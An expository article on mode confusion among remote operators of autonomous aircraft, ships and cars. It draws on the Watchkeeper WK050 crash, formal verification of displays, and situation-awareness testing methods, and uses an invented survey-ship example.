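# Verifying that remote operators know what mode an autonomous system is in

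## What a remote operator has to know about the system's state

Ships, aircraft and road vehicles that steer themselves usually have a person in a control room, often far away, who watches over them, advises them or takes the controls when something goes wrong. These systems work in several modes. A mode is a state in which the system follows one set of goals and rules and responds to commands in one way. Many systems can change modes without being told to, and the operator can then be wrong about which mode is active. This is known as mode confusion. Human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, faces the problem of how to show, before an accident happens, that remote operators know what their system is doing.

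### The loss of Watchkeeper WK050

On 13 June 2018 the British Army lost a surveillance drone, Watchkeeper WK050, because its pilot switched off an engine that the aircraft still needed. Watchkeeper's Automatic Take-Off and Landing System (ATOLS) lands the aircraft, and a display in the ground control station, where two pilots supervise the flight, shows each stage of the landing as it begins. Close to the runway, the software opens a "ground touch" window, during which the sensors have to confirm contact with the ground. If they don't detect lasting contact, the window closes after a few seconds, the software abandons the landing and the aircraft climbs away for another attempt, called a go-around. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) describes this logic in its account of an earlier Watchkeeper loss.

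WK050 was on the fourth of six planned training flights at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. The crosswind was gusting to 15 knots, and the first pilot decided to land early. *Maritime autonomous surface ships* (Lynch, Banks and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what followed. The aircraft touched down beyond the intended point, but the sensors did not register the contact, and ATOLS broke off the landing and began a go-around. By then WK050 had drifted right, off the runway, and the pilots could see grass beneath it on their video feed. The first pilot pressed the manual abort button, which had no effect because the automatic abort was already under way, and cut the engine two seconds later. The aircraft glided from a height of about 40 feet over a road and hit a tree, about 900 metres past its landing point. Lynch and colleagues put the gap between the automatic and manual aborts at four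 seconds in their timeline but two in their step-by-step model. The four-second figure fits the six seconds they allow for the whole emergency.

The Defence Safety Authority ran the inquiry, and the Ministry of Defence (2019) published a redacted copy of its report. The inquiry concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident", according to a BBC report reprinted in UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*. If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and could have made another approach. The inquiry found that the crew's loss of situation awareness was a causal factor and that the display design was a contributing factor, because the alert for the automatic abort was hard to see. It also criticised the training. According to Lynch and colleagues, the simulator offered about 71 emergencies for a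 system with 760 possible failures and alerts, and it could not simulate a missed ground contact together with a drift off the runway and a video picture.

None of this establishes what the pilot believed. Lynch and colleagues inferred that the crew thought the aircraft had come down on the grass and stayed there. With the help of four specialists, they sorted the inquiry's evidence into what the crew could perceive, what they expected and what they did. Several facts support the inference. Air traffic control had just reported a touchdown, and the camera, which the crew had turned backwards to protect its lens, seemed to show motionless grass. Earlier landings at the same airport had also drifted, so the drift alone raised no alarm. The crew knew from landing trials that a Watchkeeper loses speed faster on grass than on a runway, which made a quick engine cut seem urgent. The manual abort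 also supports the inference, because a pilot who had noticed the automatic abort had little reason to order a second one.

Still, the unnoticed abort doesn't show what the pilot wrongly believed. The pilot may have thought that the aircraft was at rest, or that it was still rolling. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of hindsight bias and their dependence on the inquiry's report. Thales, which sold the Army its Watchkeepers, also part-funded the analysis, and three of the five authors worked for the company.

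An operator can know what mode the automation is in and still misunderstand the situation, as happened in a Watchkeeper crash in 2014. FlightGlobal reports that, in turbulent air, the aircraft's computer registered a touchdown that had not happened, and the nose pitched down as it would after a real landing. The display showed the crew that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the crash from a call on the airport tower's frequency. The crew were right about the mode, in the sense that the software was running its after-landing routine, but the aircraft had not landed.

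### Modes that change on their own

A person makes a mode error by acting in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. The engine cut on WK050 fits this definition, because the command that stops a runaway aircraft on the ground will bring it down from 40 feet. Much of the early work on mode error concerned word processors and similar devices, which did nothing until someone pressed a key. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that the concept needed to be broadened because automation with more autonomy had created new kinds of problems.

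Later systems could also change mode automatically, meaning without a command from the operator at that moment. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, which contains an earlier text of the same paper, describe airliners that change mode when they reach an altitude the crew programmed long before, or when the software intervenes to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. A mode error in a word processor mattered only if the user did something, but the operator of a system that switches its own modes can also err by doing nothing, having missed a change that called for action.

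A deliberate command can also change a mode that the operator did not mean to change. Sarter and Woods discuss the Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot made a routine selection of a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Because it was that close, the same input also activated a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pointing its nose down. The crew discovered the change about ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover. As with WK050, the pilot's not expecting a mode change is inferred from the record, not measured.

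Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a simulator, on a flight with events designed to expose gaps in their understanding of the automation. During an aborted take-off, 13 of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle, the device that sets engine power, was controlling thrust. Three more could describe the active modes correctly afterwards but had not applied that knowledge during the event. The remaining four responded correctly, one of them only because he was following procedure. The pilots also had difficulty anticipating mode indications. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode was available, and only one could predict the full sequence of indications for the take-off roll.

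The sample is small and the cockpits are those of the early 1990s, so these proportions don't indicate how often a drone pilot or a ship's remote operator would make mistakes today. The kind of difficulty does carry over. These professional pilots, some with long experience of the equipment, coped well enough in routine flight but had trouble in unusual situations under time pressure.

### What there is to know, and when

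Engineers call the arrangement in all these cases supervisory control. The automation continuously steers and holds speed, while the person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Earl Wiener, a researcher on cockpit automation, heard three questions most often on automated flight decks: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? Sarter and Woods borrow these questions and add a fourth, "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?", which gave their paper its title.

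To answer Wiener's questions, a supervisor needs to know the system's autonomy state, which is its current mode, the reason for that mode, and the action the system will take next. Seconds before the pilot cut WK050's engine, the aircraft was in a go-around because its sensors had found no ground contact within the window, and it was about to climb and come round for another approach. The next action would have mattered most to the pilot, because anyone who expected a climb would have left the engine alone, whatever they called the mode.

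In her 1995 theory, Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding what it means, and projecting what will come next. These levels fit the autonomy state fairly well. An operator perceives the mode indication, understands why the system is in that mode, and uses both to project its next action. However, Sarter and Woods point out that even naming the current mode can take interpretation, because the indications in a modern cockpit amount to raw data spread over several displays. A system may also display its next action outright, so the operator can read it instead of projecting it.

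In the same paper, Sarter and Woods raised a deeper objection, that the search for a correct definition of situation awareness was unlikely to be constructive. They saw the term as a label for many mental activities, such as directing attention and keeping track of several influences at once, and thought the importance of any item of information depends on context. Mode, reason and next action should therefore not be treated as a complete list of what an operator needs to know. But this short list is easier to test than the wider notion, because a system can record its own mode, reason and planned action with a time stamp, and what an operator believes can be checked against that record.

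Mode awareness means that the operator knows the autonomy state correctly and in time to act on it. The crew at Bangalore worked out what their aircraft was doing, but by this definition they did not have mode awareness, because with ten seconds and idling engines they could do nothing useful.

### Operators who monitor, advise or drive

The term "remote operator" covers very different jobs. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes the range for road vehicles. At one end, an operator talks to a car's passengers or advises the car on how to proceed when it meets something its software cannot interpret. Another may manage a fleet somewhat as an air traffic controller does, dispatching vehicles and warning them of closed roads. At the other end, the operator takes over the driving.

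Which of the three parts of the autonomy state matters most depends on the operator's job. A remote driver most needs to know whether the vehicle is under manual control and what it will do if the connection drops. An adviser usually joins after the vehicle has stopped and has to find out why it stopped before giving useful advice. Someone who only monitors most needs to know about automatic mode changes and the vehicle's next action, because the purpose of monitoring is to step in before something happens.

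Ship designers use a finer scale, which Lynch and colleagues reproduce. It has six levels, from a crew on board to full autonomy, and one of them shows especially clearly why the operator has to know the system's next action. Under "delegated" control, the ship announces its next action and then carries it out unless the operator objects within a certain time. Silence counts as consent, so an operator who has not taken in the announcement agrees to the action without knowing it.

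People also move between these jobs, sometimes within minutes, and a call for help may come after a long quiet spell. To indicate how often humans might have to step in, Mutzenich and colleagues cite the record that the self-driving car company Waymo filed in California for 2019, which lists 110 handovers from the automation to a human in 1.45 million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. The figure is old and concerns test drivers inside the cars, but it suggests why a remote operator may start on each problem without knowing what the vehicle was doing a minute earlier.

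### What distance adds

Airline pilots can hear the engines and feel the nose drop, which can reveal a mode change they missed on a display. Hobbs and Shively's *Human Factor Challenges of Remotely Piloted Aircraft* lists the loss of such cues among the main differences between a cockpit and a control station. The crew of WK050 had no surge of engine noise or push in the back to contradict the picture of still grass. Video only partly makes up for these missing cues, and on that day it probably did harm.

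A remote crew cannot hear the aircraft or feel it move, so it depends more on the mode display. *Human Factors Implications of RPA Flight in Non-Segregated Airspace* (Roos, Reuber and Roessingh, 2014), a Dutch study for NATO, compares the remote crew's view to looking through a keyhole and concludes that such a crew relies on mode information even more than one on board. The researchers had military drone pilots talk through typical flights and then imagine what could go wrong. This method identifies credible failures but cannot show how common they are.

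The communication link between system and operator can also add a delay of hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. Hobbs and Shively judge this most troublesome when a person is steering by hand, but it also affects supervision. A display shows the mode that was active when the message left the vehicle, so after a mode change an operator can read it correctly and still be wrong about the current mode until the update arrives. A two-second delay would have used up a third of the six seconds that the WK050 crew had.

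An interruption in the link can also change the system's mode. Many systems have a predefined fallback state that they enter when they can no longer operate within their limits, and loss of contact is a common trigger. Roos and colleagues describe an interruption too short for the crew to notice but long enough to set off an automatic change of flight mode. When the picture returns, everything looks normal, but the crew still believes the aircraft is in its earlier mode.

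Several crews may control an aircraft in turn during a long flight, from the same console or from stations far apart. Each crew inherits the aircraft's current mode, even if the previous crew doesn't mention it. Roos and colleagues warn that a handover in the wrong mode sets up the next crew for error. One operator may also oversee several vehicles. Mutzenich and colleagues expect this on the roads, because having one operator for each car would be uneconomical, and Lynch and colleagues expect it at sea. Roos and colleagues reconstruct an accident of this general type, in which a drone took off by itself and the operator lost it. Their interpretation, which differs from that of the official investigation, is that the operator had set the control station for flight in order to connect to a second aircraft while the link to the first was still live.

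People have more time to act when controlling a ship than an aircraft, but less than the ship's low speed suggests. Lynch and colleagues note that a heavy vessel responds slowly, so people have to decide on its course earlier.

### A survey ship that stops

An invented example combines these difficulties. A small uncrewed ship maps the seabed off a busy coast, and an operator ashore oversees it and two others. The ship has five modes. In route-following, it runs along planned survey lines. In traffic avoidance, it slows, stops or turns for another vessel, then goes back to its line. In position-holding, it stays where it is. In return, it follows a stored route to harbour. In remote control, the operator controls its engine and rudder. If the link fails for more than 30 seconds during route-following, the ship enters a fallback state in which it holds position for ten minutes, then heads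 for harbour. It does not resume the survey by itself when the link comes back.

When an operator turns from another screen and sees that the ship has stopped, at least three autonomy states would produce the same display: a working link, the vessel on its survey line, and a speed of zero.

| Mode | Reason | Next action | Effect of a "resume route" command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic avoidance | A fishing boat is crossing ahead | Resume the route once the boat is clear | Cancels the avoidance and sends the ship towards the boat |
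| Position-holding (fallback) | The link failed for 40 seconds | Head for harbour ten minutes after stopping | Restarts the survey, as the operator would wish |
| Position-holding (ordered) | The previous operator stopped to lower an instrument on a cable | Stay until someone gives a new order | Drags the instrument along the seabed |

The name of the mode is not enough for the operator to know how to respond. A ship that is holding position shows the same mode whether it stopped for traffic or because of a problem with the link, but its next action and the right response differ. An operator who wrongly assumes traffic will wait for the ship to carry on, and ten minutes later the ship will turn for harbour instead, perhaps across a shipping lane. Wrongly blaming the link is worse, because the operator will press "resume route" while a boat is crossing and create the danger that the ship had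 stopped to avoid.

Evidence of what an operator knows about the system's state has to be indirect, and there are four views on what should count. The first is that engineers can check displays and mode logic for possible confusion before anyone uses them. The second is that testers should ask operators, during a test, what the system is doing and why. The third, held by people who distrust such answers, is that testers should judge operators by what they do when the mode changes. The fourth is that safety should not depend on the operator's awareness, so the ship should stay safe even when the person ashore has misunderstood why it stopped.

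## The view that the design itself can be checked for mode confusion

A simulator trial shows what some operators did in a few situations, and people who prefer to start with the design point out how few. Even if the Watchkeeper simulator had offered all 760 of that system's possible failures and alerts, testing each one alone would not have covered combinations. There are 288,420 possible pairs, and a crew that spent ten minutes on each would need about five and a half years without a break. Most of those pairs are probably harmless or impossible, but someone has to examine them to find out which.

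A computer can check a ship's design for mode confusion because the ship is in one mode or another, and a limited set of events moves it between them. Engineers can write this down as a state machine, which lists the states and the events that lead from each to the next. A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of events until it finds no new states, including sequences too rare or too dangerous to stage. This is a form of formal verification, which Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* as proving mathematically that a suitably scaled model of a system does or does not have some desirable property.

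Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, studied the part of an aircraft's control system that works out pitch and roll commands. In their example, pilots never select the mode called ROLL directly; the system enters it when another mode ends. The team started with 19 known ways of entering ROLL and tried to prove that there were no others. The failed proof exposed two more. Several of the original 19 also needed correcting. One did not hold if a pilot pressed two particular switches at once, which few testers would think to try. Joshi and colleagues concede that none of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people familiar with the specification had not listed them all.

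### The survey ship's HOLD label

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann applied this kind of search to the operator as well as the machine. Degani had already used a car's cruise control to show that a formal description of modes can expose likely mode problems. He and Heymann published their method in 2002 in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*. The method needs descriptions of the machine's modes and what moves it between them, what the operator has learned about the machine, and what the display shows in each state. The analyst runs the same events through the descriptions of the machine and the operator, and searches for any state in which the machine would not do what the operator would predict.

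Suppose the builders of the survey ship put a mode label at the top of the operator's screen that reads SURVEY, TRAFFIC, HOLD, RETURN or REMOTE. The label reads HOLD both when an operator has ordered the ship to stay in place and when the ship is in its fallback state after a link failure. The only explanation of HOLD in the training manual is that the ship keeps its position until the operator orders it to move.

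The analyst starts both descriptions in route-following and cuts the link for 40 seconds. The ship stops. When the link comes back, the label reads HOLD, and the imagined operator correctly believes that the ship is holding position. A check that compared only the names of the modes would pass. The analyst then checks what each description allows to happen without a command. After ten minutes the ship will leave for harbour, but the operator, going by the manual, expects it to stay. The analyst has now found a mismatch and the sequence of events that leads to it.

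Rewriting the manual or adding training would not resolve the ambiguity, because the screen reads HOLD for both kinds of hold. An operator who knows the difference may have been busy with another ship when this one stopped, and could not tell from the screen which of two predictions about the ship is correct. The smallest display change that would fix this is adding two words to one label.

| State of the ship | Old label | What a well-trained operator can predict from it | What the ship does next | New label |
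|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold ordered by an operator | HOLD | It will stay, or it will leave for harbour | Stays until someone gives an order | HOLD |
| Fallback hold after a link failure | HOLD | It will stay, or it will leave for harbour | Leaves for harbour after ten minutes | HOLD, THEN RETURN |

With the new labels and the corrected manual, the search finds no mismatch between the two holds, but it covers only what the analyst wrote into the descriptions. If the analyst also requires the operator to know when the ship will leave, the check fails again until the screen has a countdown. The plain HOLD label doesn't show that an instrument is hanging from the ship on a cable, and "resume route" would still drag it along the seabed. The model also needs an entry for the link, because during the last ten seconds of a 40-second outage, the screen ashore still shows SURVEY although the ship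 has gone into its fallback state. A label sent from the ship can't fix this, so the control room has to mark its own picture as out of date.

### Repairs that create new surprises

A design with four or five modes can be checked on paper, but an airliner's autopilot is better checked by computer. In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators, and one crew climbed through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. The captain had set 5,000 feet, which armed the autopilot to stop the climb there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to a capture mode, which flies the levelling-off curve, and this change disarmed the earlier setting. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of capture mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and the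 crew levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, reduced this episode to three variables: the autopilot's vertical mode, whether the capture setting is armed, and whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will level off. Pilot and autopilot agree as long as one rule holds:

pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is in capture mode)

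Rushby gave the rule to Murφ, a search program from Stanford University. In 0.24 seconds it produced a sequence that breaks the rule and matches what the captain did: arm the capture, approach the altitude, change the rate of climb.

Finding this fault again proves little, since the simulator crew had already found it. Nancy Leveson, who works on software safety, and her co-author Palmer had examined the same fault by hand and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. Rushby ran the search on the repaired design and found a new surprise. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its present altitude for a while, the capture would be gone afterwards. When he removed that effect, he found that a second press of the capture button, which was supposed to cancel the capture, did not do so if the aircraft had already begun to level off. Once he made the button do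 nothing during that phase, the search ended without an error. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might upset other functions, and Rushby was able to find where it did with very little effort by using the search.

Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot. He also claims that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial test of the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, whose models do not include a person, so the claim is less well supported for systems with human operators.

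Leveson's own approach began with a list of six design features that can cause mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists them: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. Most of them have already come up. The HOLD label is an ambiguous interface. Watchkeeper WK050's pilot ran into a limit on authority when the manual abort button had no effect, and at Bangalore, routinely selecting a lower altitude had the side effect of idling the engines.

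Leveson calls automatic mode changes indirect, and Rodriguez and colleagues work through an example from an airliner's descent. If the aircraft is still above its speed limit at a certain height, the software stops the descent and levels the aircraft until it has slowed down. A speed warning appears on one display and later disappears. The display that names the mode does not change, even though the aircraft has entered and left a different mode. The researchers suggest announcing "stop descent" and "begin descent". They invented much of the design in this example because they did not have the details of the real system. The example still shows how a reviewer can use the list, and why the list is not enough by itself. Leveson and Palmer had concluded that analysts could identify such errors only if they added a simple model of what the operator expects to the software specification.

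### Gaps in the cruise control standard

Researchers can check a written standard in the same way before anyone has designed a display. *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2020) examines the international (ISO) standard for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. Byrnes and Sturton turned four of Leveson's six features into properties a well-behaved system should have, and listed every case in which the standard permits a violation.

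| Property | What it requires | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same mode, internal variables and inputs always lead to the same next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The same is true when only the variables that the driver can see are equal | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | The same driver input in the same mode always leads to the same next mode, whatever the traffic or the internal variables | 8 | 8 |
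| Direct mode changes only | The mode never changes without an input from the driver | 24 | 18 |
| Total | | 116 | 62 |

To check the first three, Byrnes and Sturton compared two copies of the same system. Consistent behaviour, for instance, requires that

(m₁ = m₂) and (u₁ = u₂) and (e₁ = e₂) and (v₁ = v₂) → (m₁′ = m₂′)

where m is the mode, u the driver's input, e the input from the surroundings, v the variables that the driver can see, and m′ the next mode. The survey ship breaks this rule. Take two copies that are both holding position, with the same sea around them, no command from the operator and the same HOLD on the screen. If one of them has a hidden timer that is about to run out, it will leave for harbour and the other will not. The longer label makes the two screens differ, so v₁ no longer equals v₂ and the rule is satisfied.

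The cruise control standard has a very similar problem. When the car in front stops, the system enters a mode also called Hold, and after a set time it drops to Standby. A driver who does not know about the timer may think the car is still in Hold. Byrnes and Sturton suggest addressing this problem through the display. They would change the standard itself where it lets the car leave Hold automatically without specifying the conditions or the next mode, a gap that contributes to 54 of the 116 violations.

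To judge whether a violation was dangerous, Byrnes and Sturton put a hypothetical driver who is wrong about the mode through eight traffic scenarios. The driver wants to go straight or change lanes, and the cars in front and behind each speed up or slow down. The driver acts as if the car were in the wrong mode, notices the mistake and corrects it after 1.5 seconds. A second program, which handles continuous motion, worked out the starting conditions from which the driver avoids a crash, with and without the confusion. If the confusion made any otherwise safe starting condition unsafe, they counted the violation as dangerous.

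The 62 dangerous cases are therefore possibilities, and the analysis does not measure how often drivers would meet them. Carmakers can also close many of the gaps in the standard. The scenarios are harsh in starting the cars only 4.5 metres apart, but lenient in assuming that every driver notices the mistake after a second and a half. That delay comes from experiments on people taking over from automated driving. A remote operator would also face communication delays in both directions, which would probably make more of the 116 cases dangerous.

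Not all 116 are defects to remove, either. A ship that has lost contact with its operator has to change mode without a command, so the fourth property is bound to fail unless the designers remove the need for separate modes. They can still make sure that the operator can anticipate such a change or find out about it as soon as the link allows.

### Reviewers with a list of rules

Formal models take specialists to build. A less demanding method is to have experienced reviewers compare the display with a set of design rules, or heuristics. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025) lists 14 of these. Under the rule on modes, the display should convey the current mode, how the automation works in it, the goals that belong to it, and the conditions under which the system will change to another. Another rule is that users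 should be able to reasonably predict what the automation will do. A reviewer applying these rules would reject the old HOLD label without running any search, because the label gives no condition for leaving the mode.

Reviewers can also catch faults that a mode model leaves out. Watchkeeper's display announced WK050's automatic abort, so the abort and the landing would have had different indications in a formal description, and the display could have passed a formal check even though the alert was hard to see. One of Jalaeian and colleagues' rules calls for signals that users can pick out even on a crowded display. Another calls for the display to reveal when the automation has misread the world, even if the automation has not detected this itself. In the 2014 Watchkeeper crash, the crew and the computer agreed about the mode while the aircraft was still in the air, so comparing the two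 would not have revealed a problem.

The rules came from a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comments from practitioners. In the first round, eight people tried a draft on five designs. In the second, thirteen others with one to 25 years of experience each scored two technologies from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and explained their scores. These rounds improved the wording but did not measure whether reviewers with the list find more real faults than reviewers without it, and Jalaeian and colleagues say that such testing is still needed. A reviewer who knows the rule may still read HOLD without learning that there is a timer. Even after Joshi's committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists had chosen which modes deserved attention, a formal search was needed to complete the list of ways into one of them.

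### Remote operation is mostly unexamined

Formal proofs about mode confusion in remote control rooms are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. The closest work is hazard analysis, in which engineers reason systematically about what could go wrong without searching every state. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) propose a database of hazards for the centres from which people monitor and control ships, so that engineers need not start the analysis from scratch for each new pairing of ship and centre. In their paper, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, they note that few earlier studies considered these centres. In one literature review they cite, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was the only method that had been applied with explicit attention to the communication between ship and shore.

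STPA starts from the losses the analyst wants to prevent. The analyst maps who controls what, looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, and asks why someone might give them. On the survey ship, this would probably identify the risk to the instrument on its cable, which the mode model missed. The loss is losing the instrument, the unsafe command is "resume route", and someone might give it because the screen shows only HOLD. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to mode confusion. However, STPA relies on the analyst's judgement and doesn't guarantee that every sequence of events has been considered.

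### Operators who don't look, or believe something else

The most serious objection to checking a design is that a correct display can go unread. Rushby tried to allow for this by adding an event to his model that makes the pilot misremember whether the capture is armed, and the search reported errors everywhere. The errors disappeared when he added a light that is on whenever the capture is armed and had the pilot look at it before every action. But he assumed that the pilot would always look, and he acknowledges that the approach cannot detect problems caused by excessive demands on an operator's attention.

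Rushby's treatment of the forgetful pilot has another weakness when applied to remote supervision. He compared the pilot's belief with the autopilot's state only when the pilot acted, because he reasoned that disagreement at other times does no harm. But a supervisor can also go wrong by doing nothing. The survey ship's operator presses no button before the ship turns for harbour, so a check tied to the operator's commands would not flag the old HOLD label. For a supervisor, the comparison has to cover every moment when the system might act by itself.

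The model of the operator may also be wrong. Analysts usually take it from training materials, and Rushby cites a suggestion by Javaux and Polson that people unconsciously simplify what they have learned by dropping the parts they rarely use. A rule about what happens ten minutes after a link failure could be among the first they drop. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke instead interviewed a user about an autonomous wheelchair and compared the answers with a description derived from its program code. This method captures a real person's beliefs, but the interview covered only one person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) criticises most formal work for using fixed or idealised models of people. In its method, a simulation of human thinking generates behaviour, and an algorithm condenses that behaviour into a state machine that a model checker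 can use. The resulting operator model can be no more accurate than the simulation. If the automation has no safe strategy with that operator, the method is to refine the operator model or change what the automation may do.

A wrong operator model matters more for some findings than for others. Rushby's second surprise rests on what pilots expect after selecting altitude hold, and he grants that several expectations would be reasonable. A trial could show that no pilot shares the one he chose. The HOLD label is faulty whatever operators expect, because it looks the same in two states that call for different predictions. An operator with only the label to go on will sometimes be wrong, however able or well trained. Defenders of analysis have a good answer to the objections here, since they can show without a trial that a display lacks something an operator needs. But they can't show that an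 operator will use what the display provides, so a design that passes the analysis still needs a trial.

The search also helps testers choose which situations to stage. Joshi and colleagues meant their list of ways into ROLL mode for pilots and engineers, who could judge which ones were likely to confuse a crew. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined an exhaustive search with simulation to find such problems early in a design. On the survey ship, testers can reuse the sequence that exposed the problem with the old label to test the new one. They cut the link for 40 seconds while the operator is busy with another ship, restore it, and ask the operator what the stopped ship will do next.

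## The view that operators should be asked what the system is doing

Two operators watching the stopped survey ship could expect different things to happen next and still behave the same way. Suppose one knows that the link failed and that the ship will leave for harbour ten minutes after stopping, and is happy to let it go, while the other thinks it will stay where it is. Neither touches the controls, so a tester who recorded only their commands could not tell them apart until the ship began to move. If the tester had asked them four minutes after the stop what the ship would do next, their answers would have shown the difference six minutes before it moved.

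People who favour asking point out that a supervisor's job is mostly to watch and leave things alone, which gives a tester little behaviour to judge. Knowing why the system is in a mode, or what it will do next, may not affect what the operator does until it is too late to help.

Even plentiful evidence of an operator's behaviour can mislead about what mode they think the system is in. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) describes a driver who answers a text message while the car is only assisting with the driving. The driver may believe that the car has taken over completely, or may know that it hasn't and text anyway. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, but a clearer mode display would help only in the first. A driver who is wrong about the mode can also do the right thing by coincidence or because the display prompted it. Plum and Shi base this on argument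 rather than an experiment, and they don't estimate how often any of it occurs. They know of no established standard method for measuring awareness of driving modes, and they recommend combining several methods.

Military testers hold a similar view. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, warn against assuming that operators have good situation awareness because they perform well. They cite a study in which Endsley questioned operators directly and found that those using a fully automated system understood their situation less well than those with partial automation or none.

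### Stopping the test, or asking while it runs

The best-known way of asking is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. While the operator works in a simulator, the tester stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens, asks a set of questions, and then resumes the simulation. The score is the share of answers that match the true state of the simulation at the stop. A common rule of thumb is to wait three to five minutes before the first stop, so that the operator has time to form a picture of the situation, and to leave at least a minute between stops.

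Because SAGAT blanks the screens, operators have to answer from what they already know or can work out from it. SAGAT is therefore well suited to testing whether they noticed an automatic mode change, but it can't show how quickly an operator who missed the change would have discovered it by looking at the display.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues introduced in 1995, keeps the simulation running and the screens on. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when their workload allows, and the tester times the correct answers. Someone who already knows the answer should give it at once, someone who knows where to look should need a little longer, and someone who has lost track should take longest. A fast, correct answer shows that the operator can produce the information quickly with the display available, but not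 whether they knew it before the question came.

SPAM can miss the moments when operators lose track of a mode, because they are most likely to do so when they are busy and they accept questions when things are quiet. If an operator handling a near-collision leaves a question about another ship waiting for five minutes, they have had time to catch up before they answer. Testers should therefore report how long each question waited and how many the operator never accepted, as well as the answer times.

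According to Green and colleagues, reviews that pool many studies find both methods reliable. This does not establish that operators who score well also perform well. Both methods interrupt the work, which makes them hard to use on a real vessel or in a realistic field trial. Green and colleagues suggest adding short exercises to such trials, in which testers can ask questions and know the true answers. They suggest running these either in a simulator or as a separate outing of less than a day with planned pauses.

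### Questions about the stopped ship

Good questions come from the decisions operators have to make. In a goal-directed task analysis, the tester interviews experienced operators about their goals, the decisions those goals require, and what they need to perceive, understand and predict for each decision. On the survey ship, an operator needs to know why the ship stopped to decide whether to press "resume route", and when it will leave to decide whether to warn nearby vessels.

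Suppose a tester uses the 40-second link failure to check the new label, HOLD, THEN RETURN, and stops the simulation four minutes after the survey ship halts.

| Question | Answers offered | Correct answer, from the ship's log |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode is the ship in? | Route-following, traffic avoidance, position-holding, return, remote control, don't know | Position-holding |
| Why is it in that mode? | An operator's order, another vessel, a link failure, a fault on board, don't know | A link failure |
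| If nobody sends a command, what will it do next? | Stay as it is, resume the route, head for harbour, don't know | Head for harbour |
| When will it do that? | A number of minutes, or don't know | Six minutes (accept five to seven) |

The questions need neutral wording so that they don't reveal the answers. An operator who thought the survey was still running would learn otherwise from "Why did the ship stop?", and "When will it leave for harbour?" would reveal the next action. The operator should not be able to go back and change an earlier answer. The condition "if nobody sends a command" is also necessary, because an operator who intends to restart the survey could reasonably answer that the ship will resume its route.

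The tester should mix these four questions with others about the traffic, the weather and the other two ships. Operators who discover that every question concerns the mode label will start watching it, which will raise their scores but make them worse at something the tester isn't measuring.

Existing question sets can serve as models. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, wrote a bank of 91 yes-or-no questions for a simulated cockpit. One asks whether the tracking task, which the autopilot normally handles, is in manual mode. Another asks whether the autopilot is running on its secondary computer, and a third asks whether the participant expects it to fail within 15 seconds. The bank covers the current mode and the next change well, but it has no question about why the autopilot has disengaged. The simulated autopilot could disengage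 because both flight computers had failed or because several aircraft were nearby, so a question about the reason would have been easy to add.

A wrong answer has several possible causes, and a short quiz after the run helps separate them. Plum and Shi borrow a distinction between knowing what a system's modes do in general and knowing which mode is active at the moment. Suppose an operator fails the question during the run but says in the quiz that a link failure leads to a ten-minute hold and a return to harbour. That operator knows the rule but missed the event, which suggests a problem with the display or the demands of the other ships. An operator who fails both probably needs better training.

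Testers also need to check the operator's answer against both the ship's log and the last message that reached the control room. Late in a link failure, the screen ashore can still show SURVEY after the ship has stopped. An operator who then answers "route-following" is wrong, and would look inattentive if testers checked only the ship's log. The last message would show that the operator had read the display correctly but the display was out of date. A more knowledgeable operator would answer that the link is down and the ship has probably just stopped, so the answer form should have room for that.

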